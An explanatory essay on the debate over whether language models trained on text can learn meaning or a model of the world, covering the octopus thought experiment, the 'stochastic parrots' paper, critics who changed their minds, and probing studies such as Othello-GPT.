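Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind to build general AI, so he already believed it was possible. But he trained as a neuroscientist, and he had expected learning about the world to require more than text. In Patel's interview *Demis Hassabis*, from early 2024, he said that five or more years earlier he would have thought a network might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps a more brainlike one, to acquire concepts and abstractions. He still thought this was true of neat, explicit concepts, but language models seemed to have learned implicit ones without such a breakthrough. He was also surprised that they had "some sort of grounding" before they had seen any images. He offered two guesses about where it came from: the people who rate a chatbot's answers pass on some of their experience of the world, or language contains more about the world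 than linguists had supposed. By late 2025 he was more certain of the second, telling Hannah Fry, who hosts Google DeepMind's podcast, that it was "proven now".

Hassabis also told Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he would once have agreed with the many neuroscientists who think an animal has to act on the world to perceive it properly. He would have said that a system probably needs a robot's body, or at least a simulated one, to know that a glass will shatter if someone pushes it off a table. Then Google's video generator Veo 3 produced convincing liquids and materials after training on recorded video. In Fridman's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis called it "pretty surprising" that passive observation seemed to be enough.

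The two concessions are narrower than the claim that "AI doesn't need a body", which people sometimes reduce them to. A video model's success isn't evidence that text alone is enough, because the model receives a great deal of sensory data. Hassabis also made a large exception to what he conceded about text. He told Fry that much of what people know about space, movement and smell is hard to put into words, and that robots would need to learn it from experience. He still thought that scaling would not be enough without new inventions, and divided DeepMind's effort about equally between the two.

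The evidence for the claim about physics was thinner than the evidence about language. Hassabis judged Veo largely by how its clips looked, and a clip can look right while getting the physics wrong. He acknowledged this to Fry and said his teams were building a benchmark from simple, accurate physics simulations to check. He also runs the company that makes Veo, and Google could benefit from his saying that it has understood more than he thought possible. Still, he named the theory he had held and the observation that contradicted it, and few people in the industry have been so specific. He revised part of a theory, and his concession had little to do with timelines.

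### Three researchers on what surprised them

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history of natural language processing, based on interviews with 19 people who had worked in the field. Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, recalled that someone in his group got early access to GPT-3 in 2020. Potts gave it logic questions, expecting it to fail and so to show that it had only memorized the things that impressed his colleagues. After repeated attempts to prove it was a "party trick", he had to tell the group that it was much more than that.

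Potts made a prediction, chose a test that he expected the system to fail, and reported the result to the people he had hoped to convince. He did this on a small scale, but most of the skeptics never did it at all. He also chose to test logic, where a pleasant style counts for little. However, he was recalling the episode five years later, and it is unclear from his story what broader theory of language, if any, the prediction came from.

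Ray Mooney of the University of Texas found the transformer mildly interesting when it was introduced in 2017. Nearly every language model since has used this network design. Mooney told Quanta that he still thinks it is not "conceptually the right model" for processing language, but he conceded that he hadn't realized a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things if trained on enough data.

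This need not be a dodge, because a system can work well and still be the wrong model, just as a car gets people to town but is the wrong model of a horse. If Mooney means that people process language in some other way, a machine's success leaves his view mostly intact. If he means that a system needs the right concepts to perform well, his view has failed. He plainly gave up the practical expectation but kept the theory. To defend it, he would need to say what a wrong model cannot do, or how its errors would differ from those of a right one.

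Tal Linzen of New York University was surprised that language models follow instructions. He said that five or ten years earlier he would never have thought that someone could type a request into a language model and get a continuation that fulfilled it. But almost nobody had predicted that models would fail at this, because almost nobody had considered it. Developers also produced much of the ability by training models on human rankings, so it would be odd to credit scaling alone. Linzen was admitting to a failure of imagination, and did not have to change any of his theories.

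### An economist pays attention to his own exam

The economist Bryan Caplan was skeptical because of the poor record of new technologies, not because of a theory of language. After ChatGPT got a D on his fall 2022 labor economics midterm, he estimated in *AI Bet!* that 95% or more of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he compared the excitement about AI to mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, offered him a bet. By January 30, 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which could take each exam once. If it got at least an A- on five of the six, Caplan would owe Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett would owe him the same. Barnett could appeal a flawed exam or an unfair grade to another economist. By Barnett's count, Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

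Three months later GPT-4 took the same labor economics midterm and scored 73 out of 100. The cutoff for an A was 60, and only three students had done better. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning it by luck.

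Because Caplan gave numbers, others can check how much he changed his mind. If each exam in 2029 had an even chance of an A, independently of the others, Barnett's chance of at least five As out of six was 7 in 64, or about 11%. After GPT-4's result, Caplan put Barnett's chance at 85–90%, which implies a likelihood ratio between 45 and 75. The true ratio is probably lower, because an AI good enough for one exam would tend to be good enough for the rest, so Barnett's starting chance was better than 11%. It was still a large revision based on one exam, and Caplan seems to have recognized this. He first suspected that his own blog post had leaked the answers into GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him it hadn't, but he checked anyway with a new exam, reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023). GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, above his cutoff of 50 for an A.

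The first exam slightly overstated GPT-4's ability, because two of its questions asked what a particular author had argued, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. Without those two, it still scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, which is an A on Caplan's scale. It got only 3 out of 10 on a basic supply-and-demand question about licensing car mechanics.

Caplan kept his general rule that new technologies disappoint, but called GPT-4 the exception. He wrote on Twitter, as Aaronson recorded, that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf". He also revised another forecast, sharply raising his odds that the next version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would be able to illustrate his next graphic novel.

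### Were they taken in by fluent prose?

The critics who changed their minds may simply have fallen for the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see a mind behind fluent language. Researchers named the effect after a simple 1960s program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, yet some users confided in it. Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey of the field, told Quanta that GPT-3 had provoked a much stronger reaction than earlier systems partly because it produced language.

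Most of these critics did not change their minds when the prose became fluent, which suggests that fluency was not what persuaded them. Hofstadter called GPT-3's prose "fluent and coherent" in the same column in which he denied that it had any concepts, and he had been warning people about the ELIZA effect since the 1990s. ChatGPT already wrote smoothly when Caplan gave it a D, so the improvement between the D and the A was mainly in the economics. Bengio was looking for incoherence in answers that were already fluent, and Potts was testing logic.

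A stronger criticism is that they generalized too far from the tests they happened to choose. In April 2023, the month of Caplan's second exam, an economist at the University of Rochester gave GPT-4 nine questions from his recent finals and awarded it 4 points out of 90, as he reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. The prose was presumably not much worse than in the answers Caplan had liked. Someone judging how much economics GPT-4 could do that spring would have overestimated it from Caplan's exams alone and badly underestimated it from the Rochester exam alone. The criticism applies most to Hofstadter. He had dismissed GPT-3 because of a few trick questions, and in the 2023 interview he gave a general impression of accelerating progress but cited no test. His new view has held up better than his old one, but his evidence for it was not much better.

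By then, some people were too attached to the models to accept criticism of them. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, suddenly became very bad at it when the numbers had three or four digits. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly. She told Quanta it was "almost as if I'd hurt their baby".

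## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Most of the critics who changed their minds did so because a model did something they had not expected. Bender and Koller's 2020 argument that a network cannot learn meaning from text alone is harder to overturn this way, because much of it rests on a definition. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces the argument to a long Twitter dispute in 2018, sometimes called the Semantics Megathread.

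Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between those forms and something outside language, namely what people use them to communicate. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pair (e, i) if someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. "Open the window!" goes with the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window, and to understand the sentence is to get from the words to the wish. (They also define a conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every context, but this too has to connect to things outside language.)

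The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information to reveal what they are related to.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

On this view, training on text is like studying a phrasebook with the translations removed. A longer phrasebook would not help, which is why Bender and Koller say the quantity of text is irrelevant.

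Bender and Koller used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. They said meaning might be learnable from text combined with photographs, or from reading tests that mark how one piece of text relates to another. Their argument therefore applies to GPT-3. It arguably does not apply to ChatGPT, whose training also included people's rankings of its answers, or to GPT-4, which was also trained on images. A good answer from a current chatbot therefore does not show that meaning can be learned from text alone.

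### The octopus and the bear

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

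The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what A means, and A would discover this if A survived the attack.

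In the story, the octopus does not know what "coconut" means, however good its replies are, and its replies will eventually reveal this. The first claim is about understanding and the second is about behavior. Searle needed only the first, because he stipulated that the Chinese room converses perfectly. Bender and Koller also made the second, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

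Bender and Koller tried the bear attack on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in a version with 774 million parameters. In the prompt, a man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and a survivalist begins to answer. In one of GPT-2's continuations, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In others, he tells Robinson to strap the sticks to his chest, or to place them over his head, after which his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once produced a story without giving a number.

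These failures were weak evidence for the theory, because someone who thought that text could teach meaning would also have expected such a small model to fail. Bender and Koller also made a more informative prediction, writing that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May, was trained only to predict text. It got all of OpenAI's two-digit additions right when the prompt included worked examples, and about three quarters with no examples. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that by 2023 models also often gave plausible answers to requests for practical advice like the catapult question.

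Bender and Koller had said that the octopus could listen indefinitely without learning meaning. This weakens the defence that the internet is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. A more sensitive test might still expose the models, but Bender and Koller gave no date and did not say what the test would be, so this defence is hard to distinguish from the "off on timing" one.

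The prediction seems to have failed because Bender and Koller assumed that a system without meaning could handle new situations only by memorizing replies. They argued that because people constantly have new things to say, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But it could instead learn regularities that let it work out a reply to a message it had never seen, as someone who knows how to add can find a sum that is not in any table.

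The failed prediction does not refute the claim about understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction when they retell the story, and allow that A and B might never notice the octopus. Their version is much closer to Searle's Chinese room, and no performance could refute it. Bender and Koller had considered a similar way to defend their conclusion. Some translation systems train only on separate texts in two languages, without any translations. If these became as accurate as ordinary systems, they wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could likewise say that giving good advice on fighting a bear does not require understanding. The position is consistent, but each time a theorist decides that something a system can do does not require understanding, understanding explains less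 of what the system can do.

### Meaning from the relations between words

Philosophers and scientists who reject the argument reject different parts of it. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts them partly by whether they attribute to the models inferential meaning, which consists in what follows from what, or referential meaning, which connects words to things.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mostly from a concept's role among other concepts and does not depend on a connection to things outside language. Their best example is a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possible stamps, so knowing the word cannot consist in being connected to them. Knowing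 it is roughly knowing that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a way to pay, people understood at once that they could buy stamps with them. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps, payment, letters and delivery are related has learned part of what "stamp" means.

They also point to words like "justice", which have no obvious referent, and phrases like "aphid-sized accordion", which describe things that do not exist. These examples are weaker objections, because Bender and Koller allow for communicative intents about abstract or imaginary worlds.

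Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They expect that sight and action would enrich a model's concepts, much as chemistry enriched the concept of water when the word already had meaning. People who find the octopus example persuasive can also accept this view. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) credits the example with "a lot of validity" and then cites Piantadosi and Hill as a reason to update one's views.

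Whether a model can learn these roles from text is a further question. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of what A and B intend, and think it hopeless to reconstruct the intentions from it. Piantadosi and Hill reply that physicists showed in 1980 that measuring one dimension of a many-dimensional system over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the system's geometry. The analogy does not prove that text preserves enough, but it does show that one cannot tell how much is recoverable from a projection just by thinking about it.

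### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) object to the idea that a model's training data is only form. Suppose that Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

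Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, a philosophical tradition associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. According to externalists, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. He needs no experience of Peano and no accurate beliefs about him. A language model trained on the same sentence would have received a word with the same history, so whether it can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, but they think a chatbot looks more like Luke than like the ants. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, on which he learns to write ordinary messages. Most people would presumably say that Izzy can refer to Peano.

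If this is right, a model's words can refer to things it has never encountered. But it does not follow that the model has learned what the words mean, and Mandelkern and Linzen say explicitly that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Likewise, Bender and Koller's octopus might refer to sticks but would still be unable to help someone fend off a bear with them. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist point but argues that a chain of use leading back to an object does not explain how a model uses the connection, for example when it distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas.

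Externalism is also a problem for Piantadosi and Hill's claim that a person with the right relations between concepts can determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences using the word, yet they would have been talking about different liquids. A critic of Bender and Koller therefore cannot simply combine the two objections. The critic could say that meaning has two parts, and that a model learns the roles of words from its training but inherits their reference from the people who wrote the text.

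### How much of the world is in the text

The premise that forms carry too little information is the easiest to test. Bender and Koller illustrate it with a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but given no record of what the programs do when they run. They argue that the model could not work out a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a model could conceivably learn what the code means from the tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

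That condition looks unnecessary. The best way for a network to predict the number at the end of such a line is to work out what the code does, and training rewards this even without an explanation of what a unit test is. Ordinary text also contains the equivalent of unit tests, such as the sentence "Three plus five equals eight."

William Merrill and colleagues have studied formally how much can be learned from such clues. In 2021 they showed that statements about which expressions are equal can let a learner reproduce the relations of meaning in a language where each expression has the same value in every context. If an expression's value can change with context, as it often does in English, the task can become impossible for any algorithm. A 2022 paper by Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Linzen states a more encouraging result in its title, *Entailment semantics can be extracted from an ideal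 language model*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal." However, no actual model is ideal, and someone could know everything that follows from "Rex is a dog" without knowing whether Rex is a dog.

Text also reflects the world in a looser way. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, quote Søgaard's explanation that people who describe a hiking trip tend to mention mountains, trails and camping because these things go together in their experience. A model can therefore learn something about which things go together from how words are used together. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3 was given the numerical codes for a few colors and asked for the codes of others. It did well, which suggests that it had already learned from text roughly how the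 colors are arranged.

Bender and Koller's other example is a system trained on English text and a large set of photographs. They called it ridiculous to expect this system to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing in its training links the words to the pictures. Researchers have since tried a similar but easier task. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck" in a text model, they can look for groups of pictures with the same relations in an image model, and match words to pictures on that basis alone. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues did this with separately trained models and no paired examples. With ten categories, they matched up to 100% correctly. An image classifier they built this way put 51.1% of pictures into the right one of ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing.

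The classifier had only ten categories to choose from and was still wrong about half the time, but it did better than guessing. It should not have if text contained no information about what its words refer to. Ramidi and Scharp warn that similar training methods might make any two models look alike. That could explain a general resemblance between the models, but it would hardly explain why the word "cat" was matched with cats.

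Coelho Mollo and Millière raise an objection that goes back to the 1920s. One can easily find some mapping that preserves the structure of one set of things in another, so reference must involve more than a match in structure. They are right, but the matches become less arbitrary as the number of items grows. Ramidi and Scharp cite Roads and Love, who found it easier to match concepts across words, images and sounds as they added more concepts.

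Ramidi and Scharp suggest giving the octopus a camera. It could photograph its surroundings, look for a mapping between the pictures and the islanders' words, and use that mapping to form an image of a coconut without having seen one. Bender and Koller could reply that a camera supplies the kind of grounding they always said would help. But the photographs would have no captions, and most of the information about what "coconut" refers to would come from the text. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that text contains too little information. An octopus with no camera might still be unable to connect its words to anything, so a weaker form of Bender and Koller's conclusion may still hold.

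### Training that depends on the facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even a model without a camera may be able to connect words to the world. They first separate five things that people call grounding. A word can be connected to the thing it refers to, to sensory images, to other words, to a store of facts, or to the understanding two speakers share. They argue that only the first of these, reference, matters here, because sensory images, other words and stored facts are themselves representations, so one can still ask what connects them to the world, and shared understanding raises the same question.

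Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network could train on the lifetime recordings of millions of people and learn to predict how a recording will continue. It would have rich connections between words, sights and movements, but like a language model, it would be working from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Their argument rests on a theory of what makes an internal state about something, whereas it was the abilities of a video model that led Hassabis to doubt that a machine needs a body.

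According to that theory, an internal state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and the system kept the state because this information helped it succeed. They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told them, and models get information from people in a similar way. Predicting the next word does not obviously meet the second condition, since success at it depends only on other words. But developers also train chatbots to give truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. If a state survives this training because it helps the model get facts right, its function is to track those facts, and it misrepresents them when it fails to do so.

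A 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem* tentatively suggests that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough for a model to learn meaning. For example, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, and these states affect which moves the models predict.

The argument from truthfulness has a weak point, because the people who rank a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer seems true, so training may favor states that help the model to be believed. Reasoning models are a better example, because much of their training uses problems whose answers software can check, though most of those problems are in mathematics and programming. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, asked what makes a language model different from a simple automatic controller, whose internal states engineers also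 adjust until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some very simple devices have states with content, since they do not claim that having such states amounts to understanding. But then they have shown less than Bender and Koller denied. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

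### What about intentions?

Bender and Koller's best reply to these arguments is that they defined meaning in terms of communicative intents, not reference alone. A system's words can refer, and its internal states can track the world, without the system trying to communicate anything. On this view, the octopus sends signals and A alone makes sense of them.

The answer depends on what counts as an intention. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish between having something to express and trying to achieve something by expressing it. They think a model has something to express if its words come from internal states with the right conceptual roles. They think it probably also does some implicit planning, though less than a person does. Mandelkern and Linzen consider only what it takes for a word to refer to something. They argue that a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use the word as the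 speech community does, since young children refer to things without any idea of such a community. They say it is unclear whether a model can have even that intention, and some philosophers would require it to have consciousness or goals of its own.

This objection is serious, but it is about the kind of system doing the learning rather than what text can teach. A being with intentions, like Izzy in the chamber, might learn a lot from text alone. If a model lacks intentions, it is not obvious that adding photographs to its training would supply them, although Bender and Koller allowed that photographs might help.

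Bender and Koller also appealed to how children learn. Toddlers learn a new word from someone attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Dutch children who watch German television do not pick up German. In one experiment, babies learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Bender and Koller concluded that machines should not be expected to learn meaning from form alone either. But the Mandarin experiment counts against this inference, because the sounds of a language are part of its form, and the babies failed to learn them from passive exposure. Language models learn form extremely well that way, so the limits of babies are a poor guide to the limits of networks.

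### Where the argument stands now

Koller's current view is hard to establish. In late 2025 he was the spokesman for a research group on "Neuroexplicit Models of Language, Vision, and Action", according to Saarland University's *Article in the Saarbrücker Zeitung about the trustworthiness of AI-generated data* (2025). Work on vision and action fits the 2020 paper's advice to train on more than text, but it doesn't show whether he still expects the octopus to fail.

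In 2020, Bender and Koller described their contribution as "an argument on theoretical grounds". That description fits their claim about understanding, which follows from their definition of meaning if the premises are true. It doesn't cover their predictions that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test and that no pure language model could add three and five. Someone can keep the argument and give up those predictions, but should then say that the predictions were wrong.

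The argument also does not rule out meaning in GPT-4 or the many later systems trained on images, because Bender and Koller allowed from the start that photographs might supply some of what text lacks. How much meaning those systems have learned is still an open question, and to settle it, Bender and Koller would have to say what a system that had learned more could do.

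## "Stochastic parrots": hypothesis or description?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), Bender's best-known contribution to the dispute, gave language models a nickname that stuck. A parrot repeats words without understanding them, and "stochastic" means governed by probability. Many people have since treated the phrase as a hypothesis about what language models can do, and some think the models' abilities have refuted it, but Bender says it was never a hypothesis.

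Most of the paper is about other problems with large language models. Bender and colleagues ask whether the models can be too big, and they begin with environmental harm. The paper cites an estimate that training a single network, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. They ask whether people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They also object to training on huge collections of internet text, which overrepresent some groups and their prejudices and soon become too large for anyone to document. They advise collecting only as much text as the budget for documentation allows.

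The parrot metaphor appears in a later section, on why people mistake a model's output for meaningful language. Bender and colleagues write that such text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, "any model of the world", or any idea of what the reader is thinking. They say it could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

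### What Bender says the phrase means

In May 2026 Bender published a list of "frequently unasked questions" about the phrase, and *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed her about it in June. She says that "stochastic parrot" is a description or a metaphor, so nobody can disprove it, and that it is not a low rating that a better model could improve on. She is criticizing people for how they build, sell and use these systems.

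Bender's account predates the improvements in the models. In 2023 she said that she and her co-authors had coined the phrase "to try to make it vivid and clear" that the systems don't understand, according to getAbstract's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is*. She explained it in much the same way in December 2024, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*.

But a metaphor can convey something false. An engineer who calls a bridge a house of cards means that it is weak, and is wrong if the bridge carries heavy trucks for fifty years. "Stochastic parrot" conveys that a language model combines words by probability without reference to meaning, and according to the surrounding sentences, the text is not based on any model of the world.

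Bender and colleagues also thought tests could support part of this, writing that models were not understanding language, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". One study they cited, by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao in 2019, examined how BERT, a Google language model, did on a reasoning test. Each question gave a claim and a reason, and asked which of two further statements connected them. BERT got up to 77% right, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" often gave away the answer. They added a mirror image of each question, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that these words no longer helped. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

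This was good evidence about BERT. But if Bender counts a fall in the score as evidence that a model does not understand, she must, to be consistent, count a score that does not fall as at least some evidence that it does.

She has made claims since then that are easier to test. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said in a November 2024 lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She may have meant only that a model does not aim at the truth, so its right answers are lucky. If she meant that its answers are no better than random, she was wrong. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions would get at least half right less than once in a million attempts. By then, GPT-4 had been outscoring most applicants on graduate admissions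 tests for well over a year.

### Looking for a model of the world

Whether a network contains a model of the world is partly an empirical question. When a network processes text, it produces numbers called activations. Researchers can train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact. This doesn't yet show that the network has a model of the world, because the probe might be working out the fact itself, or the network might never use the information. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, and edit the activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

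Kenneth Li and colleagues did all of this in 2022 with a small network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of discs all over the board. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move using only lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, without the rules or a picture of the board.

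The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves and retrained the network, it still almost never predicted an illegal move in those games.

Their best probe read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They then edited the activations so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite color. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. On average, its predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the altered board by between two and three squares without the edit, and by about 0.1 squares with it.

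The edits matter most for the 2021 passage. Bender and colleagues had said that a model's *text* was not grounded in any model of the world. Someone could accept that and still think the network stores all sorts of information. The edits showed that Othello-GPT's output depended on the board it stored.

The main criticism concerns what sort of model this is. In 2024, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" argued that the network works out the board with many narrow rules, each for a particular square in particular circumstances, rather than one general rule for turning discs over. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness that year in a network trained on New York taxi routes. Its directions were nearly always possible to follow, but the street map they implied contained streets that could not exist, and the network coped badly with detours. A patchy model like this may fail where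 a coherent one would not, but it is still a model, and Bender and colleagues had ruled out any model of the world.

It is also fair to object that Othello is a very small world, which its moves describe completely. In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that a language model might have a model of its own closed world. He argues that it still can't refer to the state of *our* world, because it has learned only how people talk, and that even a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left is just responding to more text.

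Salvaggio's distinction is reasonable, but how people talk depends a good deal on how the world is. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that simple probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2, which had been trained on ordinary text. This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits because the probes do not establish how Llama 2 uses the information, but the arrangement of cities is still a fact about our world. To defend the 2021 sentence, Salvaggio has to read "model of the world" as something like up-to-date contact with the world, which makes the claim much narrower than most readers would have thought. Salvaggio finds the denial of any model of the *reader* the hardest of the three to accept, since developers use people's ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader.

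### Did readers turn it into a forecast?

Readers did add a good deal to the paper, and Bender has reason to complain. She and her co-authors never wrote that larger models would stop improving. They expected models to keep growing as long as size correlated with better performance, and they described models as having "bulldozed" existing tests of understanding. They worried that researchers would learn nothing from this about how to build a system that understands. Someone who reads "stochastic parrot" as "will never pass the bar exam" is attributing to them a forecast they didn't make.

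Some critics also attribute to Bender and colleagues a cruder view than they held. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay that distinguishes at least seven claims people make with the phrase, suggests that the original definition describes a Markov chain, a system that picks each word from those that followed the same few words in its training text. But Bender and colleagues contrasted these older models, which usually look back five words or fewer, with transformers, which they knew could stay on topic for paragraphs.

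Like the octopus argument, the passage is about systems trained only to predict text, so it arguably does not cover a chatbot with a search engine, or one that developers have trained further on checked answers. Co-author Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, published a 2026 essay titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". Anyone who defends the phrase by limiting it to pure text predictors has to stop using it about current chatbots, but Bender called her 2024 lecture "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot".

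Bender and colleagues wrote in the paper that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which sounds like a limit on what models can do. But they did not name any tasks that cannot be approached that way, so the claim is not a forecast. Any later success could be counted as manipulating linguistic form, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians can write a proof as a series of formal steps.

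Bender is therefore right that the paper did not predict a ceiling, and that test scores cannot refute its claim about communicative intent, at least as she defines it. But the paper also denied that language models have any model of the world. That is a factual claim, and the evidence is against it unless it is read very narrowly. Calling it a description does not change that, because descriptions can be inaccurate. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* points out that a critic who loses on one version of the claim can move to another without acknowledging it, because the phrase "stochastic parrots" covers both.

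### What people should not do with the models

The authors now talk much more about the conduct of the people behind the models. Bender's *Media* page includes a joint statement from March 2023, in which all four responded to the open letter that Bengio signed. They blamed present harms on the people and companies deploying automated systems. *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), Mitchell's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, was about measuring training data, evaluating systems and making companies more transparent. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the 2021 paper and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In a podcast that Duran (2026) introduces in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she criticized the environmental toll of data centers and said they aren't really necessary.

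Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. In an interview about the book, *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* (In These Times), Bender called language models "models of the distributions of word forms in large, stolen, undocumented" training data. The phrase combines a claim about what the models are with an accusation about how companies got the text. She also objected to an insurer's automated system for denying healthcare, a different kind of technology. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies, and that lumping them together helps companies sell them.

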